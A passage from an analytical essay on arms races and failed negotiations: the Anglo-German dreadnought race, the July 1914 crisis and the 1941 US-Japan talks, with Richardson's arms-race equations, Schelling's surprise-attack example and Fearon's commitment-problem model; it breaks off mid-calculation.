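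King Edward VII visited his nephew, the Kaiser, that August. Edward had a paper setting out British concerns but did not bring it up, for fear of spoiling the mood. The diplomat Charles Hardinge raised the subject instead. The Kaiser replied sharply that Britain had no reason to worry, and went away thinking he had convinced his visitors. The exchange closely resembles Butterfield's "irreducible dilemma", although German plans gave the British better grounds for fear than Butterfield's account requires.

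In the autumn the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was building an extra battleship. The ship was one due in 1909, for which a shipyard had requested an early contract to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. Without inspectors, the British had no good way to tell this from a secret acceleration, and Germany could have given the same explanation in either case.

The Admiralty now asked for at least six dreadnoughts. The ministers David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill objected to the cost, while the Conservatives and the Navy League campaigned for eight with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". In February 1909 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, settled on four at once and four more by the spring of 1910 if Britain needed them. The government eventually paid for all eight. The budget that funded them caused a constitutional crisis, and the Liberals lost their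 majority in the election that followed.

Rough yearly figures from the History Learning Site, an educational website, show why the British were alarmed and what happened afterwards. The table adds up each side's new dreadnought battleships, leaving out battle cruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour.

| By the end of | Britain | Germany | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
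| 1909 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 1910 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 1911 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 1912 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 1913 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| 1914 | 29 | 17 | 12 |

Bönker counts 45 British and 26 German capital ships at the outbreak of war, including battle cruisers and ships still under construction. Germany had fallen well short of two ships for every three British ones.

Germany could not easily pay for more ships. Britain had raised new taxes, but the German parliament strongly resisted when the government there tried to do the same, and German government debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow came to doubt that Germany could afford both Europe's largest army and its second-largest navy, and he resigned in July 1909. Tirpitz replied that Germany had already spent too much to stop, and that the political coalition behind the navy might react unpredictably if it did.

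### Haldane in Berlin

Germany backed down in a crisis over Morocco in 1911, and Tirpitz used the public anger to promote another navy bill. The bill became law in May 1912. It added three battleships to the programme, for a total of 41, and kept three of the fleet's five squadrons in active service.

The new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to end the race. Germany needed money for its army because Russia was expanding its own, and he hoped an understanding with Britain would make Germany less isolated. In February 1912, while German leaders were still considering a new naval bill, the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin.

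The Germans offered to accept British naval superiority and were willing to delay some of the new ships. In return they wanted Britain to promise neutrality in any war in which Germany could not be said to be the aggressor. The British wanted Germany to drop or sharply reduce the new bill. They would promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany and would discuss colonies in Africa, but they would not promise neutrality.

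A neutrality pledge was a problem for Britain because it would leave France without British help in a war with Germany. If Germany won, it could afford a far larger navy and would have little reason to respect an old limit on its ships. This was a commitment problem, because the pledge would help cause the shift in power that made the naval limit worthless. Britain could also keep its naval lead by spending money, so a German promise to accept that lead was worth fairly little.

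Germany had a similar reason not to limit its ships first. The fleet was its main means of putting pressure on Britain, and if Germany gave up part of it, it would get in return a promise covering only "unprovoked" attacks. Britain could decide what counted as provocation. A war that began between Austria-Hungary and Russia and drew in their allies might have no obvious aggressor, so Britain and Germany would probably disagree about what the promise meant just when Germany needed it.

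A smaller deal was conceivable, in which Germany slowed its building programme in exchange for the weaker British promise. But Tirpitz could effectively veto any agreement, even though successive chancellors and most of the civilian foreign policy elite wanted one. Bönker concludes that the talks never had a chance of succeeding, because neither side would accept terms that put it at a disadvantage.

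### Churchill's naval holiday

Churchill, who had opposed the dreadnoughts in 1909 because of their cost, became minister for the navy in 1911. In March 1912 he publicly proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany did not start the three large ships it had planned for 1913, Britain would not start the five it would otherwise build in response. He repeated the proposal in 1913, but Germany did not accept it.

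A pause in battleship building would have been fairly easy to check, since a battleship took years to build on a large slipway. But it would also have preserved Britain's lead at no cost, and Germany had started building to reduce that lead. Shipyards in both countries would also have lost work.

Bönker writes that talk of naval holidays after the failure of 1912 was purely propaganda, whereas Baliga and Sjöström treat Churchill's offer as sincere. The offer could have been both. Churchill probably expected a refusal that would make Germany look bad, but a pause would have helped Britain so much that his government would have had strong reason to honor the agreement if Germany had accepted.

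The British and Bethmann Hollweg both seem to have negotiated in good faith. The British did so out of self-interest, to limit the cost of a clear naval superiority that they had no intention of giving up. Bethmann Hollweg wanted a settlement but could not promise the navy's cooperation. Tirpitz did not want a settlement, because mutual restraint would have left Britain supreme at sea. He preferred a race, an order of preferences that game theorists call deadlock. Reassurance cannot stop a race with a rival who has these preferences. To stop, Tirpitz would have had to conclude that Germany was losing, and he was very slow to admit it.

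### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pacifist, tried to describe arms races mathematically. He let x and y stand for the arms of two states and wrote

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's arms grow. The coefficient k measures how strongly it reacts to its rival's arms, and the coefficient a measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constant g represents grievances or ambitions that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The corresponding values for the second state are l, b and h.

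Arms settle at a stable level if ab > kl, which means that restraint must outweigh reaction. Suppose the two states are identical, so that l = k, b = a and h = g. Growth then stops when each state's arms reach g/(a − k). If a is 1 and g is 10, the results are:

| Reaction, k | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final level of arms for each state | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |

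The grievance is the same in every column. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the final level five times higher, and at k = 1 there is no final level.

Richardson tested the idea on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. If the two sides react alike, adding the equations gives

growth of the total = (k − a) × total + (g + h),

so a graph of yearly growth against the total should be a straight line. The combined budgets rose from about £199 million in 1909 to about £289 million in 1913, in yearly steps of roughly 6, 10, 24 and 50 million. These four points lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.73. Since the slope is k − a, reaction was stronger than restraint and the race was unstable. The line reaches zero growth at a total of about £194 million, and by the same equation budgets below that level would have fallen.

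The fit is striking, but it is based on only four points, and many kinds of accelerating growth would produce nearly the same line. The budgets also leave out Britain and went largely to armies, so they don't test the model on the naval race. That race was losing importance for Germany just as army spending was growing fastest.

A more basic objection is that Richardson's states "react automatically" and never decide anything, as Fearon (2011) notes in *Arming and Arms Races*. The naval race depended on several decisions that could have gone differently, such as Tirpitz's choice in 1905 to copy the dreadnought and Asquith's choice to make four of the eight ships conditional. Richardson's equations can describe what happens if governments keep reacting in the same way, but they don't explain why a government would do so or stop.

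In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly choose whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If the states are patient enough and conquest is worth enough to them, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none. They stop at the first whole number of units above 1/(m − 1). Each state stops after one unit if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, after three units at 1.5 to one, and after eleven at 1.1 to one. As m approaches 1, the number of units each state builds before stopping grows without limit.

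The states in this model race without any misunderstanding and stop once they are safe. If one can build faster than the other, as Britain could, it ends up with more arms, and war may then break out later in the race. So the race can end with or without war.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at serious disputes between major powers. He measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing and multiplied the two rates, so that a dispute scored highly only if both sides had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with 3 (4%) of the 71 others.

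Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, criticised Wallace's coding and index, changed both, and examined major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no arms competition before them. In Wallace's data, 23 of the 26 wars followed an arms race. A difference this large suggests that the results depended heavily on how Diehl and Wallace each defined an arms race and a separate dispute. World wars are especially awkward to count because each can be recorded as one war or as many pairs of enemies.

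Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, repeated the test with different measures of an arms race and different sets of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars did not change it much. In many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had both counted as ending peacefully, the two countries went to war within five years. These findings make it hard to dismiss Wallace's result as a product of his coding, even if his 82% is too high.

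Still, governments arm when they expect war, so a race may precede a war without causing it. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998), a reply to Sample, called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious, a question that better counts of disputes alone can't settle.

More recent work gives some reason to doubt that military spending directly makes conflict more likely. In *Military Spending and War*, a working paper covering 161 countries over 75 years, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) found no short-run rise in conflict when a country spent more. Ten years after a 12% increase in spending, conflict was about 2% less likely than average. They argue that the true effect may be more favourable still, because countries that expect a war spend more beforehand, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is.

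But this is not a test of arms races, because a country can raise military spending without any rival responding, and most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars. For pairs of countries, the paper finds no significant effect on direct conflict between them. It does find less conflict in later years when it also counts cases in which one country supports the other's enemies, but this result is based on only 61 conflicts. A 12% rise in military spending is associated with a 3.6% fall in the long-run risk of conflict in democracies and a 0.84% rise in autocracies. The older finding therefore still supports treating races between major powers as a warning sign of conflict, though it does not prove that they cause it.

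### A race that Britain had already won

By 1912 Britain had in effect won the naval race. It had shown that it could outbuild Germany, and the Germans were turning back to their army. Bönker says that clear-headed observers in both countries saw the outcome almost at once, that diplomats learned to set the issue aside, and that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914. So although Britain and Germany raced and then fought, their case supports Wallace less than it appears to.

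That seems right about the decision itself. If the naval balance had driven Germany to war, the danger would probably have been greatest around 1909, when the fleets were closest in strength. Some historians of the Royal Navy go further and doubt that the German fleet was ever as central to British policy as is usually claimed.

The race did make a peaceful settlement harder. It spread hostility among voters and newspapers as well as governments, and Bönker thinks this hostility influenced Britain's later decision to fight. He also argues that defeat in the race added to German leaders' panic about losing their place as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914. That claim may be too strong, because the growth of the Russian army gave them a separate reason to fear the future.

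## The July crisis of 1914

By 1914 German leaders worried more about the Russian army than about the Royal Navy. *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) reports that Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% within four years. German generals thought they could still win a war against Russia and France, but perhaps not for much longer.

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb nationalist, Gavrilo Princip, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Earlier Balkan crises had passed without a general war, and *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) notes that historians have recently called the 1914 war improbable. But by the night of 4 August, all the great powers of Europe except Italy were at war. In the last ten days of peace, their governments sent each other several proposals for a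 settlement, though most came after the decisions they might have prevented.

### From the murder to the ultimatum

Princip had received weapons and some training from renegade Serbian intelligence officers. The Austro-Hungarian government decided to crush Serbia, but Russia was Serbia's protector, so Austria first needed to know what Germany would do. On 5 and 6 July the Kaiser and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg gave what became known as the "blank cheque", a promise to support Austria whatever it did. They urged Austria to act quickly, hoping that Russia would stay out if the war was over before anyone could intervene.

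Austria was slow to act. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, at first opposed an attack because he expected it to cause a European war. Austria delivered its note to Serbia only on 23 July, with a 48-hour deadline, and had worded it so that Serbia would refuse. Austria was therefore not negotiating in good faith. Its foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, had some reason to be confident, since Serbia had backed down when he sent it an ultimatum the previous October.

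The table sets the diplomacy that followed beside the military steps. Times are local.

| When | Diplomacy | Military steps |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July, 6 pm | Austria delivers its ultimatum | |
| 24–25 July | Russia asks for a longer deadline; Austria refuses | Russian ministers agree on secret preparations, and orders go out from 4 pm on the 25th |
| 25 July, about 6 pm | Serbia accepts most of the demands; Austria breaks off relations | Serbia and Austria mobilise against each other; France begins preliminary measures |
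| 26 July | Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposes a conference | First reports of the Russian preparations reach Berlin |
| 27 July | Germany rejects the conference | German intelligence concludes that the Russian preparations are real |
| 28 July, morning | The Kaiser suggests that Austria halt in Belgrade | Austria declares war on Serbia at about 11 am and shells Belgrade that night |
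| 29 July | Grey warns Germany that Britain may fight; the Kaiser and the Tsar exchange telegrams | The Tsar approves general mobilisation, cancels it at about 10 pm and mobilises only against Austria |
| 30 July | Before dawn, Bethmann Hollweg presses Austria to accept a halt | Russia orders general mobilisation at 6 pm |
| 31 July | The Tsar promises not to attack during talks; Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising | Austria orders general mobilisation; Germany begins preliminary measures at 1 pm |
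| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia | France and Germany mobilise; German troops enter Luxembourg |
| 2–3 August | Germany demands passage through Belgium, which refuses | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Britain demands that Germany respect Belgian neutrality | Germany invades Belgium; Britain is at war from 11 pm |

### Proposals that came too late

Grey wanted the German, French and Italian ambassadors to meet him in London while everyone suspended military operations. Ambassadors had met there during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 and helped keep the great powers out. But Germany replied that it could not bring its ally before what would amount to a court.

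Austria then declared war, although its army could not invade for about two more weeks. Van Evera quotes the German ambassador in Vienna, who explained that the declaration was meant "to forestall any attempt at mediation".

The Kaiser read Serbia's reply on the morning of 28 July and decided that it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria occupy Belgrade, which lay just across the border, and hold it until Serbia carried out its promises. His proposal was a sensible answer to a commitment problem. Austria did not trust Serbia to keep its word once the crisis passed, and an occupied capital would have given Serbia a strong reason to keep it. Serbia would also have remained independent, which mattered most to Russia.

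Austria declared war about an hour after the Kaiser wrote his note. Bethmann Hollweg did not send the idea to Vienna until that evening, and he told his ambassador to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back.

Bethmann Hollweg changed his mind the next night, when Berlin learned that Grey had told the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain might not stand aside if France became involved. The chancellor sent Vienna urgent telegrams in favour of the proposed halt, but by then Austria had been at war for about 40 hours. Later on 30 July the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise against Russia because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". The Austrians therefore received opposite advice from Berlin on the same day, and they never accepted the halt.

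The Kaiser and the Tsar, cousins by marriage, wrote to each other in English as "Willy" and "Nicky". On the evening of 29 July, Russian officers were ready to telegraph the order for general mobilisation when the Tsar received a telegram from the Kaiser. The Kaiser wrote that he was trying to mediate and that Russian military measures would endanger his efforts. The Tsar cancelled the order and allowed mobilisation only against Austria.

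The cancellation lasted less than a day. Russian generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone, and they warned that improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables they would need against Germany. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, agreed and persuaded the Tsar to reinstate the order on the afternoon of 30 July.

Meanwhile the Tsar had damaged the Kaiser's trust by being frank. He wrote to the Kaiser that night that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier, as a defence against Austria. The Kaiser concluded that Russia had been preparing without telling him while asking him to mediate, and he lost interest in mediating.

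On 31 July the Tsar promised that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued, and he may well have meant it. A mobilised Russian army could have waited behind its border for weeks, but Germany's war plan did not allow it to wait while Russia mobilised.

### Why German mobilisation meant war

The German war plan, known as the Schlieffen Plan after an earlier chief of staff, assumed a war against both France and Russia. Because Russia would take longer to mobilise, most of the German army would attack France through Belgium first and then turn east. Each day of Russian preparation reduced the time Germany had to defeat France.

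The plan also depended on Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled an important railway junction. German troops had to capture its bridges and tunnels intact, so they had to attack before the Belgians were ready. Other powers could mobilise and then negotiate, but Germany was to attack as soon as it mobilised. According to Van Evera, the planners kept the Liège attack secret from the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, and possibly even from the Kaiser. Bethmann Hollweg was therefore negotiating without knowing how soon his own army had to attack.

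### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Baliga and Sjöström based their model on the work of the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether mutual fear could multiply a small chance of attack even when both sides reasoned correctly.

A simple example shows the basic mechanism. Each of two sides can wait or strike, and the table gives one side's payoffs.

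| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 8 | 2 |

Both sides like peace best. If p is the chance that the rival will strike, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) on average and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 2p. Waiting is at least as good when

10 − 10p ≥ 8 − 6p,

which means that p must be 50% or less. Now raise the payoff for striking a waiting rival from 8 to 9.5. Peace is still the best outcome, but the condition becomes

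10 − 10p ≥ 9.5 − 7.5p,

and a side should wait only if p is 20% or less.

If each side sees a 15% chance that the other has already decided to attack, each should wait in both versions. If each also sees a further 10% chance that the other will strike out of fear after misreading the situation, the total chance of attack is 25%. Both sides still wait in the first version, but in the second each should strike. Because each can work out that the other should strike too, the expected chance of attack rises to 100%, and both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 10.

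In 1914, striking often meant mobilising before the rival did. A reassuring telegram could lower the rival's estimate of p, and news of military preparations could raise it. The greater the advantage of moving first, the more reassurance was needed. In the example, a message that cuts that estimate from 60% to 30% keeps the peace if the gain from striking is 8, but not if it is 9.5.

Whether European leaders thought moving first was that valuable, and whether peace really was everyone's best outcome, are questions that the arithmetic cannot answer.

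### The cult of the offensive

Jervis described a mistaken faith in attack. Van Evera calls it a "cult of the offensive" and argues that it led leaders to greatly overestimate the value of moving first. The Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had recently shown the power of defence, yet armies across Europe adopted plans to attack.

Some of the reasoning was bad. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, he said, the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the advantage is 10,000. But the attackers have twice as many bullets in both cases, and they have to cross open ground while the defenders can fire from trenches.

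Jack Snyder, another political scientist, made a similar argument at the same time and traced the offensive plans to biases among French, German and Russian planners. An army with such a plan has good reason to hurry. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet that every 24 hours of delay in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. The Russian agriculture minister warned that delay would lead to "certain catastrophe".

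Leaders would have had less reason to hurry if they had expected to detect a rival's mobilisation at once. But Austria had secretly mobilised near the Russian border in 1912, and Russian intelligence had missed it. Sazonov also seems to have thought Russia could mobilise secretly, and officials at his ministry were astonished when the German ambassador arrived on the morning of 31 July with one of the red street posters announcing the mobilisation.

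Secrecy gained little time. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 pm on 30 July, Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11:45 the next morning, and Germany began its own preliminary measures at 1 pm. Van Evera estimates that a country could gain at most two to four days by mobilising before a rival that would otherwise have gone first. Those days would have mattered much less if leaders had expected the years of trench warfare that followed, rather than a war that an attacker could win in weeks.

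The cult of the offensive also left diplomats with little they could ask of other governments. Grey later wrote that he could not ask Russia to stop mobilising, because Germany was much readier for war and delay would be a tremendous risk. He might have asked Russia to prepare only to defend itself, but Russian war plans were offensive and included no clearly defensive preparations. In this respect, too, Europe was close to the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds.

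Van Evera calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure", meaning that fear of being attacked first explains part of it. He gives more weight to the German and Austrian belief that they would be weaker in a few years, which was a motive for preventive war. Not everyone felt they had to mobilise first. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought that Germany could wait two or three days after Russia mobilised, because it would still finish sooner.

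More recent research is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the opening essay of *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg cites evidence that some German generals did not expect a quick victory. Moltke had predicted in 1905 that even a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle". General staff studies had found that the German army could not surround and destroy the French army as the Schlieffen Plan required.

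This weakens the claim that German leaders were simply deluded about what an attack could achieve, though it does not quite refute the claim that they thought days mattered. A general who doubts he can win quickly may still think a slow start will make him lose, and Moltke talked this way in late July. But a leader who expected a long war and risked it anyway must have had some reason other than confidence in the offensive.

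### Did German leaders want war?

In the 1960s, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted a European war, had decided on one at a meeting in December 1912, and used the murder in Sarajevo to start it. In *Origins of World War I, Part II*, Van Evera summarizes the Fischer school's view as the claim that Germany wanted the war, caused it, or both.

Hardly any historians still accept that Germany decided on war in 1912, and in 1988 Fischer denied ever having said so. A more moderate version of his case is much harder to dismiss. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, replying to Trachtenberg in Jervis and colleagues, both hold Germany mainly responsible. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local victory over Serbia because they thought it might be their last good chance to fight Russia.

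Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, agrees that the war was not an accident. He denies that German leaders misjudged modern warfare, lost control of events or attacked because they feared their enemies would move first. If he is right, Schelling's example does not describe Germany in 1914, because in that example peace is worth more than a successful first strike.

On this reading, reassuring Germany would have been useless. The Kaiser's telegrams and the plan for a halt in Belgrade would have changed little, because the men who ran German policy did not want the settlement these offered. A threat of British intervention might still have worked. Van Evera concludes in his 1984 article that German leaders probably preferred war against France and Russia to peace, but preferred peace to a war that also included Britain.

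Bethmann Hollweg's behaviour fits this ranking well. He did little to restrain Austria while he hoped for British neutrality, but pressed for a halt within hours of learning that Britain might fight. Grey's warning might therefore have been the most useful message of the crisis if he had sent it before 23 July. But the British cabinet was divided and might not have let him send it that early. An early promise to fight could also have encouraged Russia and France to take a harder line.

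### Did the timetables take over?

Many writers have described the crisis as a "war by timetable", a phrase from the British historian A. J. P. Taylor. In this account, the statesmen wanted to step back at the last moment, but their mobilisation plans committed them to war. In the best-known scene, on 1 August, the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east after hearing, wrongly, that Britain might keep France out of the war. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. Many observers think he exaggerated the difficulty, and Russian generals may have done the same when they told the Tsar that he could not mobilise against Austria alone.

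Trachtenberg, in Jervis and colleagues, doubts that the plans took control away from anyone. The Russian and French governments understood the risk they were taking. Russian ministers knew that their preparations of 24 and 25 July could provoke Germany, so they tried to hide them. On 29 July, Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day, the French advised Russia to say that it was slowing its preparations while it continued them.

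Trachtenberg also argues that the military moves are hard to separate from the diplomacy. Governments usually make painful concessions only when war seems close, so the same steps that made war likelier also gave them a reason to settle. It is not surprising, then, that Germany showed interest in a compromise only at the end. But the German plan left very little time between becoming frightened and having to attack. Leaders could have chosen freely and still had too little time, so Trachtenberg's argument does not show that the timetables were harmless.

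He argues that governments missed an opportunity that had little to do with railways, because they spent surprisingly little effort on the terms of a settlement. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that there must be a way to give Serbia "her deserved lesson" without taking away its sovereign rights. The Kaiser suggested something close to this the next morning. If Russia and Germany had worked out such terms before Austria declared war, they might have had a deal to put to Vienna. On this reading, better talks could have worked, but they would have had to begin earlier and deal with what Serbia would have to do.

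### Sharing the responsibility

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely than Fischer did. Clark takes Austria's complaints about Serbia seriously and says that the Russian preparations of 24 and 25 July greatly increased the chance of a general war. Trachtenberg adds evidence that some French leaders also thought the moment was favourable. On 30 July General Castelnau, the second most senior French officer, wrote that "from a strategic point of view we would never find a better occasion".

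The French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote in his diary on 6 August that the worst thing that could happen would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation. The war had already begun by then, so this is weak evidence of what he had wanted in July.

Schuker replies in Jervis and colleagues that such thinking was mostly confined to soldiers in France and Russia, who had little political power. Copeland adds that the French and Russians saw war as imminent because Germany was bent on it. These replies are fairly persuasive about the governments' motives but less so about the effects of their actions, since Russia could make war more likely by mobilising even if it acted out of fear.

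If Clark is right, negotiation could have succeeded only if several governments held back at once. Suppose Austria, Germany, Russia, France and Serbia each had an 80% chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance of all five doing so would be about 33%. In reality the chances were linked, because restraint by Germany would have made restraint by Russia much easier, and vice versa. But Austria wanted a war with Serbia from the start, so the others would first have had to persuade or force it to accept something less.

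## The talks between the United States and Japan in 1941

In July 1914 German leaders feared that Russia would be too strong for them within a few years. Japanese leaders had a similar fear of the United States in the autumn of 1941, but they had much less time, because the United States had stopped selling them oil and they could estimate when their stocks would run out. Even so, Japanese and American diplomats were still exchanging proposals eleven days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

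### From the first talks to the embargo

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, in a war that had grown much larger than its army expected. In 1940 it signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy, hoping to keep the United States out of the way while it expanded into South-East Asia. In *Japan's Decision for War*, the US Army historian Morton describes the oil shortage as both the main problem for Japan's war planners and the reason the country was moving toward war. Japan imported 80% of the oil it needed from the United States in 1937, according to the magazine Financial History (2020).

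Secretary of State Cordell Hull and the Japanese ambassador, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, began talking early in 1941. Hull wanted Japan to accept four principles: respect for every nation's territory and sovereignty, non-interference in other countries' affairs, equal commercial opportunity, and no change in the Pacific except by peaceful means. Japan could hardly accept the first without giving up its war in China.

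In June Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and Japan's leaders disagreed about how to respond. The foreign minister wanted to join the attack, the army wanted to go south, and the prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoe, wanted an agreement with the United States. At a conference in the emperor's presence on 2 July, they decided to continue the talks while advancing south, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

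Japan then demanded bases in southern Indochina, a French colony. On 24 July President Roosevelt offered to guarantee Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the colony became neutral. Japanese troops moved in the next day, which put them within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, against the advice of the head of the navy, Admiral Harold Stark. Britain and the Dutch supported the freeze. Japan now had no dollars to buy oil with, so the freeze became an embargo.

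The American government had avoided an oil embargo against Japan for years. The State Department explained that the public had disliked anything resembling sanctions, and that other oil-producing countries would not join an embargo unless the United States promised them military help. After July 1940 the government had even licensed about 22 million barrels of crude oil for export to Japan, by the department's count. That was more than Japan had bought from the United States in any year of the war in China, though about three-quarters of it had not yet left port when the department made the count.

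### How the oil set a deadline

The embargo took Japanese leaders by surprise. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. He doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time and advised dropping the Tripartite Pact and reaching an agreement with the United States. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the economic planning board, expected Japan to collapse within two years because of the blockade. He wanted a final decision on war or peace "without hesitation".

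Foreign estimates of Japan's oil stocks varied widely. *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), a post on a blog about warships, relays a report by the American naval attaché in Tokyo. He estimated Japan's total stocks at between 6.0 and 10.8 million tons, and one of his sources put yearly use at about 5 million tons of crude oil and 0.94 million tons of gasoline. At that rate, the stocks would have lasted between 12 and 22 months without new supplies.

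Japan had to decide whether to go to war long before its oil ran out, because it needed oil to capture more. If, for illustration, it had enough for 18 months of war and used oil two-thirds as fast in peacetime, another year of talks would have left enough for only 10 months of war. In those 10 months, its forces would have had to capture the oilfields in the Dutch East Indies, get them working again and protect the tankers carrying the oil home.

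The weather further reduced the time for negotiation. The best season for an attack was approaching, and the army and navy chiefs warned that missing it could mean a delay of many months and expose Japan to a Soviet attack on Manchuria. On 24 September they asked for a decision by 15 October.

### Konoe's summit

Konoe tried to break the deadlock by asking to meet Roosevelt in person, and Nomura delivered the request on 6 August. General Hideki Tojo, the army minister, had agreed to the meeting only on condition that Konoe use it to press for expansion to the south. Konoe probably hoped to reach terms with Roosevelt that he could not have got through his own cabinet. But on 17 August the American government replied that the two sides had to settle the main issues first. This was a reasonable precaution, since Konoe might not be able to control his army, but it removed most of the reason for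 a summit.

On 6 September another conference before the emperor adopted a compromise. Japan would continue the talks but finish preparing for war by the end of October, and it would decide on war if the talks showed no reasonable hope of success by early October. Morton notes that Tojo, the army minister, took the last provision as a decision to go to war under those conditions, while Konoe, the prime minister, apparently did not.

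The deadline arrived with no agreement. On 14 October Konoe asked Tojo to "give in for a time" on withdrawing troops from China. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and the emperor made Tojo prime minister and told him to reconsider the whole question. Tojo's cabinet met almost continuously and on 5 November reached much the same conclusion as before. Japan would make two more offers and go to war if neither succeeded by 25 November, a date it later moved to the 29th.

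### The last four drafts

The table compares the two Japanese offers with the two American replies prepared in November.

| Draft | Japanese troops in China | Japanese troops in Indochina | Trade and oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A, 7 November | Leave after a peace treaty with China, but stay in some areas for about 25 years | Leave after the same treaty | Japan treats all countries equally if every other country does so too |
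| Proposal B, 20 November | Stay; the United States does not interfere in Japan's dealings with China | Leave the south at once and the north after a peace | The United States restores trade and supplies oil |
| American interim draft, never delivered | Left for later talks | Leave the south; no more than 25,000 in the north | Limited trade for three months, including oil for civilian use |
| Hull note, 26 November | All leave | All leave | Both sides unfreeze assets and negotiate a trade agreement |

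Hull rejected Proposal A because the promised withdrawal was too vague and he could not accept its terms on trade. He thought accepting Proposal B would have been "virtually a surrender". But rejecting it outright might have given Japan a pretext for war, so American officials drafted a temporary arrangement, or modus vivendi. The army and navy liked the idea. General Leonard Gerow, who headed the army's war planning, argued that even a temporary peace would let the United States finish its defences in the Philippines.

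China was not a party to the talks, but the draft would have given oil to the country that was invading it. The Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested bitterly, and Churchill sent a cable supporting him. Hull, already pessimistic about Japan's intentions, dropped the draft.

On 26 November Hull instead handed Nomura and a second envoy, Saburo Kurusu, a proposal for a general settlement, now known as the Hull note. The State Department's *Outline of Proposed Basis for Agreement Between the United States and Japan* (1941) was marked "tentative and without commitment", and a covering statement described it as an effort to bridge the gap between earlier drafts. According to the State Department's *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941), Kurusu asked whether this was the reply to Japan's request for a modus vivendi, and Hull answered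 that he had to treat the request as he did because of so much public turmoil in both countries.

The note set no deadline, but Japan's own deadline was three days away, and Japanese leaders took the note as an ultimatum. A fleet of aircraft carriers had already left northern Japan for Hawaii, though Japan still planned to suspend all operations if the talks succeeded. On 1 December the Japanese government decided on war, and on 7 December the carriers attacked Pearl Harbor. Nomura and Kurusu delivered the message ending the talks about an hour after the bombing began.

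### Why the stronger side's promises are worth little

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains how two states can fight a war that both would rather avoid, even if they understand each other perfectly. Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and A is growing stronger, so that its probability of winning a war rises from p1 now to p2 from the next period on. The winner keeps the whole prize forever, and fighting lowers B's payoff by c. Each state values a payoff one period away at δ (delta) times the same payoff today.

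Let p1 be 0.3, p2 0.7, δ 0.9 and c 1. If B goes to war now, its expected payoff is

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c = 0.7/0.1 − 1 = 6.

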